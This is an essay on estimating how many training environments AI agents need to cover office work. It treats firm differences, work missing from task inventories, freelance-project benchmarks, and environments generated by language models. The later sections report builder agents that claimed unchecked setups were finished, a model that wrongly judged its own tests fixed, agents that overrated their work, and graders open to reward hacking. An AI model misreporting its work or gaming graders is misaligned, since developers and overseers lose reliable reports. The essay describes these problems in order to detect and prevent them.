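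| Rare work needs its own training | It is high for common work and near 1 for rare work | r is as high for rare work as for common work |

None of the experiments described here held out whole occupations, as an estimate for the economy requires. A researcher could train separate agents on 50, 500 and 5,000 environments from half of the major occupational groups, give each agent the same total practice, and test them on the other half. Training another agent directly on the held-out half would provide the denominator for r. The test should include both rare and common occupations. It should also use a model close to the current frontier, because most of the values of r above come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

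## Allowing for differences between firms

An agent trained to reconcile accounts still has to work with a particular company's software, rules and habits. The firm multiplier, f, is the average number of versions of each environment that developers need because companies differ. It is 1 if agents can learn a company's ways by reading its documents when they start work, and would run into the millions if every company needed its own version. A value between 1 and about 12 is much more plausible, because building an environment for a single company costs more than most companies could save. Differences that agents can't learn on the job will therefore mostly reduce coverage rather than increase the number of environments.

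### One bank fee at three firms

Suppose three firms each come across the $50 fee from the earlier reconciliation example, which appears on the bank's statement but not in the ledger.

A bakery keeps its books in a small online accounting program. The clerk records the $50 under bank charges and has nothing more to do.

A law firm finds the fee in the account where it holds clients' money. It has to keep that money separate from its own, so the clerk can't simply record an expense and leave the clients $50 short. The firm has to replace the $50 from its own funds.

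A food distributor with twelve subsidiaries uses SAP. The clerk has to enter the fee with the right subsidiary's code and get a supervisor's approval. Before doing either, the clerk writes to a colleague in the treasury department who negotiated free transfers with the bank and can usually get the fee refunded, a step nobody has written down.

| What differs | Bakery | Law firm | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
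| Software | Small online program | Legal billing program | SAP, with the company's own fields and codes |
| Data | 200 transactions in a spreadsheet file | 600 transactions and a balance for each client | 30,000 transactions in the bank's own format |
| Approval | None | A partner signs each month's reconciliation | A supervisor approves each correction |
| Unwritten convention | Ignore differences under $1 | Tell the partner about a shortfall the same day | Ask treasury before recording a bank fee |
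| Knowledge of people | The owner sometimes pays suppliers with a personal card | One client always pays in two instalments | One customer pays several invoices at once without listing them |

O\*NET describes all of this work with the same task statement.

### What an agent can read and what it has to practise

Many of these differences don't require a new environment. The distributor's codes and approval limits are probably in a manual, where an agent can look them up, though training still has to teach it to look. If every training task had the same $500 approval limit, the agent might memorise the limit and ignore the manual. A developer can prevent this by drawing a new limit at random for each task and putting it in a document the agent can open. Date formats, column names and the largest discrepancy a firm ignores can be varied in the same way. Ten settings with two options each give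 1,024 combinations, but an agent that has learned to check the settings doesn't need to practise with all of them.

Past examples can reveal some unwritten rules. The distributor's mailbox might contain eleven messages to the same person in treasury, each sent shortly after a bank fee appeared. An agent that read them alongside the ledger could work out the convention, which a new employee would probably learn by getting it wrong once.

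An agent is more likely to need new training when the work has a different structure. The law firm's ordinary account can share the bakery's environment, because only the data change. The account that holds its clients' money needs a different grader, because the bank's figure, the ledger and the clients' balances all have to agree. Different software can also make new training necessary, because an agent that has practised only in the bakery's program might struggle to use SAP even with the manual open.

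Some obstacles have nothing to do with the agent's skill, so more environments wouldn't remove them. In the early 2026 interview, Dario Amodei told Patel that companies adopting AI may have to change their security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks work before release.

An estimator therefore needs a rule for deciding which differences count towards f. One option is to give the agent the firm's documents and a few past examples, then compare its improvement with the gain from training directly on that firm's setup. If it gets at least 80% of that gain, the firm doesn't need its own version.

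### One application with different contents

The easiest way to vary a firm's circumstances is to keep the same software and change the data in it. *CUA-GYM* (Wang et al.) calls this *state injection*. Before a training task begins, a script gives the application a structured description of its starting contents, including which messages exist, what labels they have and which are unread. The paper's mock mail program can therefore open with either an empty inbox or a huge backlog.

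Each agent works in a separate session, so many agents can use one copy of the application without seeing each other's changes. When an agent finishes, the software can list exactly what the agent changed, so the grader can check those changes.

A developer could load one accounting program with the bakery's ledger and then with the ledgers of a thousand other small shops. Each ledger is part of a training task's starting state, so more ledgers add tasks but not environments, and f stays at 1.

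But state injection leaves out much of what makes the three firms different:

- Menus, fields and approval steps stay as the builder programmed them. Reproducing the distributor's version of SAP would take new code, not just new data.
- The script supplies messages that are already in the inbox, but not a colleague in treasury who answers a new one.
- Because the mocks have no sign-in process, an agent gets little practice at working within its permissions.
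- Wang and colleagues' system draws on web research, software documentation and prepared files for the contents, not on a particular company's records. A convention that nobody has published will be missing unless someone makes one up.

Invented conventions may be worth trying. A developer could plant a different one in the old messages of each training task and reward the agent for following it. The agent would then practise working out how an office does things, which is more useful than learning any one office's habits.

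All of this depends on the application working properly. A researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that many builders use AI to produce buggy clones that are useless for training. Loading a buggy clone with data from a hundred firms would reproduce the same bugs in every firm's version.

### How large the multiplier could be

Since f is an average, it can be low even if some work varies a great deal:

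f = sum over groups of environments of (share of environments × versions each needs)

Suppose 70% of environments need one version, 25% need three and 5% need ten. Then f is 0.7 + 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.95.

The number of common software products gives a middle value for f. The *Gym-Anything* catalogue has about 12 products per category, so f would be about 12 if each product needed its own version. But a few products often have most of the users. Suppose one accounting program has 60% of the market, another has 20%, and ten more have 2% each. Two versions would then reach 80% of users, and the other ten would add only 20%.

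Real market shares would improve this estimate, especially if they were weighted by the wages of the people using each product. The shares that Aggarwal and colleagues used for their catalogue are a language model's estimates, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether f is 2 or 5. Shares also don't reflect differences in configuration, since two companies can both use SAP and have almost entirely different screens.

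The top of the range is the number of firms. The US Census Bureau counts roughly six million US firms with employees. About 20,000 of them have 500 or more employees, and these larger firms employ around half of the private workforce.

The table shows how the estimate would change with f if one environment could stand for 100 task statements. That ratio gives 106 environments before allowing for differences between firms. Each version costs $600,000, the earlier figure for a complex replica with 300 training tasks.

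| Who gets a separate version | f | Environments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because agents read the context at work | 1 | 106 | $64 million |
| Users of each of three leading products | 3 | 318 | $191 million |
| Users of every product in the catalogue | 12 | 1,272 | $763 million |
| Every firm with at least 500 employees | 20,000 | 2.1 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Every firm with employees | 6 million | 636 million | $382 trillion |

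The last two rows are too high, because no firm does every kind of work and later versions should cost less than the first. Still, $382 trillion is 35 times the country's annual wage bill, so most firms would find it hard to justify even a version that cost a hundredth as much.

The same is true for a single small firm. Three bookkeepers earning $50,000 each cost their employer $150,000 a year. The environment would cost $600,000. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which adds $720,000 for 300 tasks. The total is almost nine years of the bookkeepers' wages. A bank with 1,000 bookkeepers would spend that much on their wages in about ten days, so a few very large employers might well pay for their own versions.

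### Patel's argument about the workplace

In the December 2025 essay that includes the story about the biologist and the macrophages, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people were underrating "how much company and context specific skills are required to do most jobs". An employer can teach a person these skills without building a training loop for each one. Patel concluded that AI would need to learn on the job in a similar way, and saw no robust and efficient method for it to do so.

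This isn't an argument for a large f, because if a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides isn't worth building, as Patel says, nobody will build it and the biologist's work will stay uncovered.

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that knowledge of how a company fits together, how to work with the people there and what tends to go wrong "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". As a counterargument, the essay notes that employers often say new staff take six months or more to become useful, and that those six months could perhaps fit into a model's context window, the material it can consider at one time.

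Whether what a worker learns at a firm would fit in a model's context window depends on how much detail the model needs. Patel notes that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, the small pieces into which models divide their input. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so video of it would take about a billion tokens, a thousand times what a million-token window holds. But the distributor's clerk doesn't remember every screen either. What the clerk has learned about bank fees fits in one sentence, and all the clerk's other habits and exceptions might fit in thirty pages, though it is hard to know what those pages should include.

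In the early 2026 interview, Amodei replied to Patel that coding agents already work without months of learning on the job. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code wasn't high on the list of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Patel objected that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is in the code, and few other jobs have such a record. Patel's video editors, for example, learn the audience's tastes over many months. Amodei suggested that a model doing their job could study past interviews and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions. Amodei guessed that an AI as good as an editor with six months' experience was one to three years away.

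The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a company's knowledge is recorded in a form a model can read. Bookkeeping seems closer to coding than to video editing in this respect, because past entries, invoices and emails show what earlier clerks did. Negotiating with a difficult supplier may leave no record except the final price.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* collects several replies to an earlier version of the argument, from June 2025. Patel had complained that a model helping with an essay starts to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, then loses its feel for his style when the session ends. Mowshowitz asked why Patel couldn't just start each session with a set of edited examples. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's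 podcasting tasks, and that an AI could probably run the training itself. He also argued that for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding AI back.

Patel's forecasts are now much more optimistic, but the objection remains. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, but still said that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. If the newer forecast is right, f could fall to 1 within a few years without anyone building more versions.

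### What agents have managed inside companies

The best evidence that agents can cope with one company's peculiarities comes from software. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months embedded at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

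But Anthropic is close to the most favourable setting for an agent. Much of its work is in code, its staff know the models well, and it could train the models on its own systems. The results show that an agent can be useful in a company with its own complicated setup, but they are little evidence of how useful one would be in the distributor's accounts department.

An older result points the other way. In the interview with Amodei, Patel described a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on projects they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. This could have happened because the models lacked information the developers had about their projects, or because the tools were unreliable. Agents have since improved so much that the figure is out of date.

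Surge AI's experiment with a simulated customer-support company is closer to ordinary office work. The agent's scores rose roughly 40% to 65% as much on outside benchmarks as on new tasks at the same company, though points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. The outside benchmarks also covered different kinds of work, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of moving to another firm.

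Patel's experience is only one person's, but it covers the kind of work where much of the context is unwritten. In mid-2025, Patel rated language models five out of ten on simple podcasting tasks such as text editing. By early 2026, Patel rated them about seven at choosing clips from a transcript. Both times, Patel complained that the model didn't improve with feedback as an employee would.

### Training a model for one company

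*Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as training simulations, in fields including accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. Plato says it checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. This kind of grader could catch an agent that recorded the distributor's bank fee correctly but skipped the supervisor's approval.

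Stanciuc also reports that another training firm, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. At $600,000 each, that would pay for about 1,700 environments, less than a tenth of the number of large US firms. Those environments would be a good sample of how companies differ, which is useful if agents learn to adapt to companies they haven't seen.

The alternative is to keep training a model on one company's work after deploying it there. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, described a problem with this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. This happens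 both with training on examples and with a newer method in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has more context. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it preserves these abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

In the June essay, Patel says that the models that have successfully kept learning from their users have each had one task to learn from millions of people. The coding tool Cursor, for example, uses more than 400 million requests a day to update a text-completion model that predicts which edits programmers will accept. A single clerk's work provides far less data. Patel speculates that a model could make up for this by "dreaming", that is, building its own simulation of a user's workplace and practising in it. Every company might then have its own environments after all, but computers would build them, and the developer wouldn't have to budget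 for them in advance.

Measuring f directly would require several real firms that do the same kind of work. A researcher could train an agent on reconciliation at ten firms and test it at ten others, first with no help, then with each firm's documents, and then with past examples as well. Suppose the agent does well at eight of the ten new firms. The value of f then depends on why it failed at the other two. The failures alone don't show that a fifth of all firms need their own version, which would put f above a million. If both failures involve SAP, one more version might fix them, which would make f 2. If each firm has its own unwritten rules that the agent couldn't work out, f stays at 1 and the estimate of coverage for reconciliation should fall by about a fifth.

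## Adding work that task inventories leave out

O\*NET's task lists describe the main duties of a job and skip most of the small steps between them. An agent could practise every task on the bookkeepers' list, and adapt easily to any firm, without ever having emailed a supplier a second time about a missing receipt. The last term of the formula, u, adds environments for work the lists leave out. It is probably small, because most of that work could go into environments that developers would build anyway. The omissions matter more for coverage than for the number of environments, since an agent that can do every listed task may still be unable to do the job.

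### What is missing

The omissions are of several kinds, and only some of them call for more environments.

| Kind of omission | Example | What an estimator should add |
|---|---|---|
| New work | Checking the ledger entries that an AI agent posted overnight | More task statements |
| Work too small or obvious to list | Chasing the supplier for the receipt | Training tasks in existing environments |
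| Coordination between tasks | Holding back a payment because the purchasing team is disputing the delivery | Environments for whole projects |
| Rare emergencies | Paying staff by hand after an attack locks the payroll system | Faults in existing environments |
| Tacit judgment | Sensing that a polite request to change a supplier's bank details is a fraud | Past cases to learn from, or lower coverage |
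| Unpaid work | A parent contesting a hospital bill | Nothing, if the estimate is of paid work |
| Work found mainly abroad | A clerk in Brazil getting the tax authority to authorise an invoice before the goods leave | Nothing, if the estimate is for the US |

A developer can cover the case of a missing receipt by leaving the receipt out of the starting files and adding a simulated supplier who answers only the second email. The environment already includes the accounting program and the inbox.

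Emergencies are harder to identify than to simulate. O\*NET's task list can omit a duty that falls to one worker in five, because it sets a 25% minimum for relevance. To identify emergencies, a developer would have to ask experienced workers what has gone wrong in the past.

Unpaid work needs a separate inventory, such as the time-use survey that Aggarwal and Welleck used for everyday activities. That survey doesn't help much with paid work, because it records time on the job without breaking it down into tasks. For an estimate outside the US, an inventory such as the European Union's ESCO database would be a better starting point than O\*NET with a percentage added.

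### How old the statements can be

O\*NET is slow to add new work. Workers who answer its survey can write in tasks missing from its list, and analysts review these additions. Tasks that pass review stay on a list of emerging tasks until a later survey measures how many workers do them and how important they are.

If O\*NET updated 80 occupations a year, the number in release 29.0, it would take about eleven and a half years to update all 923, and the average occupation's data would be nearly six years old. O\*NET can update the fastest-changing occupations sooner, but then others wait longer. The data files give a date for each statement, so an estimator can calculate the actual ages and how much of the wage bill depends on old statements.

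The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), on which the task inventories are based, changes even more slowly. The government last revised it in 2018 and plans the next revision for 2028. An occupation that appears in between has no code of its own, so the government counts its workers under an existing title or a catch-all one.

The 338 emerging tasks equal 1.8% of the task statements in the current release, which is a rough minimum for how much new work is missing. Some of them only revise existing statements, but the list also leaves out any new tasks that workers haven't reported yet.

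### New job titles since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024), a study in economic history, gives a much larger estimate, that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate is based on the titles that the Census Bureau added each decade to the index it uses to classify people's descriptions of their jobs.

O\*NET dates from the 1990s, so most of the titles added since 1940 were already in use when its list of occupations was drawn up, and the 60% figure is not the share of work it is missing. The missing share depends on how much new work appears between updates. If the share of employment in old titles fell at a steady rate, from 100% in 1940 to 40% in 2018, it fell by about 1.2% a year. At that rate, new titles would account for about 7% of employment after six years and about 13% after eleven and a half.

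These figures still measure titles, and a new title may describe work people already did. "Sommelier" entered the census index only in 2010, long after waiters began recommending wine. Even when the specialty itself is new, it can consist largely of tasks that O\*NET already lists under another occupation.

The opposite error is just as likely, because a count of new titles misses tasks that change while the title stays the same. Bookkeepers wrote in paper ledgers in 1940, and today they correct what software has imported from the bank. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay and colleagues, 2020) examined job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found that a substantial part of the shift away from routine tasks took place within narrowly defined job titles.

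New work can also be a new combination of old tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Every task in such a project might already be in O\*NET. In that case, an agent would need practice combining the tasks, and adding statements to the list wouldn't help.

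### From single tasks to whole projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each includes a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and cost a median of $200 and a mean of $633.

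The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a client's brief for home plans. The brief supplies a scanned official plan, photographs and measurements, and asks for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A task inventory would describe this work in several statements about drafting, interior design and computer graphics, but the client needs all the parts to describe the same rooms.

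In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. RLI reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
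| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic published the latest score in the benchmark table it released with Fable 5.2. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, compares that score with the 17.9% scored by the version from two months earlier. The next-best models score much lower than Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and warns against treating the leading score as the share of jobs that AI will remove.

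When the index came out, the best agent could complete only one in forty of its freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues noted that on GDPval, by contrast, models were close to human level on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search. The difficulty of combining tasks may not explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks also test different work. The freelance projects include 3D modelling, architecture and animation, whereas the agents' few early successes, according to Scale Labs, were mostly in audio work (such as sound effects), image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

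The reasons for failure support this second explanation. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects it analysed had poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete. Only 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed from one view to the next. A project could fail in more than one way. For the agents of 2025, these results suggest that bad parts were a bigger problem than parts that didn't fit together.

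### Do the parts add up to the job?

One reason they might not is that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If an agent completes each of a job's n steps with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole job with probability pⁿ. Signal65, a technology analyst firm, found that a model that completes 98.6% of single tasks would finish about 90% of five-step IT workflows. The formula gives 93% for five steps, and the steps in which the model has to retrieve information account for the rest of the drop. For twenty steps, the formula gives 75%.

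If this were the main obstacle, agents would fail more often on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety checked for this pattern in the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly.

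So the kind of work mattered more than the amount. Errors could still compound within one kind of work, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, including coding. The multiplication also assumes that an agent never notices its own mistakes. An agent that catches half its errors before they do damage would complete about 87% of the twenty-step jobs instead of 75%.

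A more serious problem is that work can satisfy every item on a list and still be unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that a product could meet the criteria but fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they had evaluators judge each product as a whole instead. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of the room and an attractive picture made with an image generator. Both files could have passed a checklist that required a 3D model and a realistic picture, but a client who wanted to move the bath would have found that the picture didn't come from the model.

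Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which a model has to gather the context itself. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that meets two-thirds of the criteria saves an employer much less than two-thirds of the labour if a person has to find and fix what it got wrong.

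A whole project is still only part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't imply that AI could automate an entire profession. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and written it down. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Neither O\*NET's statements nor the index captures well the work a freelance designer does to persuade a client to drop a bad idea.

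### Learning the connecting work from listed work

Agents may not need separate training for unlisted work. Chasing replies, checking figures and keeping files consistent are part of almost every office job, so an agent could learn them in any environment that is realistic enough. For example, bank reconciliation already requires the agent to notice errors, and if the task starts with a receipt missing, the agent also has to ask for it. If so, agents would learn the unlisted work while training on listed work, and u would be close to zero.

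The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the latest gain large enough to show that the model can do previously impossible tasks. He also quotes Anthropic's statement that the model controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained to do. Transfer from software to robot arms would be a larger step than an office agent needs to learn a task such as chasing a receipt.

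But the scores can't show what caused the improvement. Developers may have trained their models directly on whole freelance projects, which would be a reason to add environments for such projects to the estimate. The testing setup also improved between October 2025 and July 2026. The Center for AI Safety raised the agents' original budget of $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

It also added a second agent that reviews each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This helped because the working agents tended to overrate their work. Checking one's own work is the kind of small, obvious step that task inventories omit. Agents trained to complete tasks had evidently not learned it well enough, but developers can attach a reviewer to any agent, which partly fixes the problem without new environments.

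A cleaner test would give two agents the same amount of practice, one on separate tasks and the other on whole projects made up of those tasks. If both did about equally well on new projects, an estimator could stop adding environments for whole projects.

### Making the allowance

Until someone runs that test, the allowance should have two parts:

u = m × (T × s ÷ k) × f + P

Here m is the number of missing task statements as a percentage of the listed ones, and P is the number of extra environments for whole projects. The first part includes f because firms also differ in how they do new work. The table uses 106 environments, the number needed to cover 10,600 non-physical statements when k is 100 and f is 1.

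| Assumption | Environments added |
|---|---|
| Missing statements: 1.8%, from the emerging tasks | 2 |
| Missing statements: 13%, from the growth of new job titles | 14 |
| Missing statements: 10%, but only ten can share an environment | 106 |
| Whole projects: one environment for each of Upwork's 64 categories | 64 |
| Whole projects: one for each occupation with some non-physical work | 847 |

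Adding a percentage for missing statements hardly changes the total if new work can share environments as easily as old work. The third row shows the total if it can't. New work often comes with new software, so a lower k for the missing statements is plausible, and an estimator should test one.

The last row is almost certainly too high. The Center for AI Safety ran its agents on a single Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, which was meant to serve every kind of project in the index. Most of those projects differ more in their files and instructions than in their software. Upwork's 64 categories are a more sensible upper figure for freelance work, although they leave out much of what employees do inside companies. They also miss some freelance work, since Mazeika and colleagues obtained seven projects from categories that Upwork doesn't list.

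For whole projects, grading is likely to cost more than the environments. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work and kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected. But 64 attempts at each project would leave people with 15,360 products to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but an agent trained against it would have a strong incentive to produce more pictures like the one of the bathroom.

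Coverage estimates also need correcting for unlisted work. Weighting by wages divides an occupation's entire wage bill among its listed statements, as if workers did nothing else. To correct this, an estimator could ask a sample of workers to log what they do for a few weeks and match the entries to statements. Suppose bookkeepers spend 32 hours of a 40-hour week on listed work and eight on chasing replies, sorting out misunderstandings and other things that match no statement. If environments cover 60% of the listed work by wages, they cover only 48% of what the employer pays for, unless training on the listed work also teaches agents to do the rest.

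## Generating environments with language models

Language models can now build an environment for about $4.10, plus $0.18 for each training task, according to He et al. At those prices, an environment with 300 training tasks would cost about $58, and building one for each of the 10,600 non-physical task statements would cost about $620,000. The earlier estimate for the same number of environments, based on the price of a high-quality replica, was $6.4 billion.

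A $4 environment is much simpler than a $300,000 copy of Slack. The $4 price is for the method used in *Agent World Model*. *EnvSched* (2026) describes that paper's environments as programs backed by databases, which agents operate through tool calls. Even if better environments cost 100 times as much, the total would be only $62 million. The lower price doesn't change N, because a cheaper environment doesn't cover more work. Developers can now afford far more environments than before, so it matters more how many of them are good and how many are really different from each other.

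A developer also wastes money by training on bad environments. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that reinforcement learning on one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in computing. Training on 300 tasks in each of 10,600 environments would then cost between $32 million and $3.2 billion. If a quarter of the tasks were faulty, the developer could waste up to $800 million.

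### Keeping the builder away from the grader

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang and colleagues used a team of agents to make each training task. Suppose the task is to highlight in light red every cell in a revenue column that is below the column's average. First, a model writes the instruction and lists the files and data the task needs. A building agent then prepares two virtual machines (simulated computers), one with the starting state, a spreadsheet with no highlighting, and one with the goal state, the same spreadsheet with the correct cells highlighted.

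A second agent writes the grader. It can read the instruction and inspect both spreadsheets, but it can't see the scripts that made them. Wang and colleagues separated the two jobs because a single agent tends to write a grader that repeats its own construction steps instead of checking whether the task is complete.

A third agent coordinates the other two and accepts their work only if it meets five conditions. Both setup scripts must run without errors. The grader must score the goal state exactly 1 and the starting state exactly 0, and it must contain no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If the work fails, the agents revise it for up to five rounds.

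These conditions test the grader on only two spreadsheets. A grader that gave full marks for any red cell in the column would pass, and an agent could earn the reward by colouring one cell. A final filter checks for such problems. Several language models from different families vote on whether the task is clear, possible and hard to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the task, and another model judges the result from the final screen. If that judgement repeatedly differs from the grader's score, the task goes back for repair.

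The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112 in 110 applications. About 88% of the tasks that reached the filter passed it, though this figure excludes tasks on which the agents never agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the graders check only the final state. An agent that deleted the spreadsheet and rebuilt it would score as well as one that made a clean edit, though a real employer might object to the deletion.

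A similar team of agents built the 94 mock websites. One agent studied the real product and wrote a specification, a second wrote the code, and a third tried every button and reported any differences from the specification. This testing catches a broken button, but not a feature that the first agent forgot to specify.

### Auditing the builder's work

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal and colleagues had agents install real software instead of building imitations of it. A building agent writes the setup scripts, looks for realistic data, starts the program and takes screenshots to show that it works. Without supervision, the agent often used placeholder data, left the program on the wrong screen, or declared the setup finished without checking it. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added an auditing agent, which compares the screenshots, logs and scripts with a checklist and sends back a list of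 problems. The building agents also keep shared notes on what worked, so later applications take less time to set up.

Auditing works better when the auditor is a different model from the builder. Across ten applications, a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per application than a model auditing its own work. In OpenELIS, a program for medical laboratories, the model that checked its own work accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the setup script and found that the data was written into the code, although comments labeled it as coming from public health agencies.

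Once an application works, an expensive agent writes about five seed tasks for it, running the software to test them. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses these as examples to write 75 more without opening the software. This produces about 16,000 tasks for 200 applications. Aggarwal and colleagues removed near-duplicates and tasks whose opening screen didn't match the instruction, which left 12,103 tasks, or about 76%.

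In a test on ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks written from seeds started in the right state, compared with 55.2% of those written without them. This check covers only the starting state, so a task can pass even if it is impossible to complete.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared ways of grading 60 attempts. Scripts written by a model agreed with human judges only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they couldn't read the files the agent had produced. A model that scored the attempts against a checklist, with access to the correct answers, agreed 93.3% of the time. The scripts might have done much better if each had first been required to recognise a finished example, as in *CUA-GYM*, so the result is a better reason to test generated scripts than to abandon them.

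### Starting from existing code

Software development has a huge supply of material that already contains most of a training task. Programmers propose changes to code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, through pull requests. A good pull request comes with a description of a bug, the code that fixes it, and tests that show the fix works. The description serves as the instruction, the code as the reference solution, and the tests as much of the grader.

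*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests and filtered them to about a million. For each one, an agent built a working copy of the project and wrote a grading script that had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Some scripts met this requirement by searching the code for the text of the fix, so another model rejected any script that didn't run the program. The agent succeeded on 75.9% of the candidates. Adding a smaller batch of pull requests that had no linked bug report brought the total to 807,693 training tasks from 52,960 projects, or about 15 per project.

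Chen and colleagues found that some of these tasks still had ambiguous instructions, the wrong software setup, or tests that didn't match the description. They built an agent to detect low-quality tasks, but it was right on only 79% of human-labelled examples.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) generates command-line tasks without using existing projects. A model writes an instruction and a hidden answer, sets up the files, and writes tests that must fail before the agent starts. OpenAI's o3 model then attempts each task 16 times, and the system discards any task that o3 never solves.

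This last step removed about half the candidates and left 3,255. The discarded tasks included impossible ones and possible ones that were too hard for o3. The model also succeeded on every attempt at about half of the remaining tasks, so a model of similar ability would learn nothing from those. Only about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 candidates would be useful for training such a model, though the smaller models Gandhi and colleagues trained did learn from the collection.

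Newer collections often have more environments or more ambitious tasks. *SETA* (2026) has 4,567 command-line environments and lists another collection with more than 254,000. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has 10,159 environments in which agents must rebuild whole software projects instead of fixing single bugs. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) has 64,888, mostly for office work and software engineering.

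### How often generated tasks are faulty

Checking can remove most impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes an audit of 720 tasks on generated websites. In the raw environments, 12.4% of tasks had passed an automatic check but were impossible. More thorough verification and repair reduced this to 2.3%.

Faulty graders seem harder to fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model wrote new tests for programming tasks whose original tests were open to cheating. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. In another run, a model judged the new tests without running them and concluded that they had fixed seven of the eight tasks, but running them confirmed only one fix. As with the patient data in OpenELIS, checking what the code did was much more reliable than trusting a model's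 account of it.

Small ambiguities can also make a grader unfair. A manual check of 20 environments in *ProbeAgent* (2026) found that six had either a wrong answer or an unclear output format, such as a requirement for exact spacing that the instruction never mentioned. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

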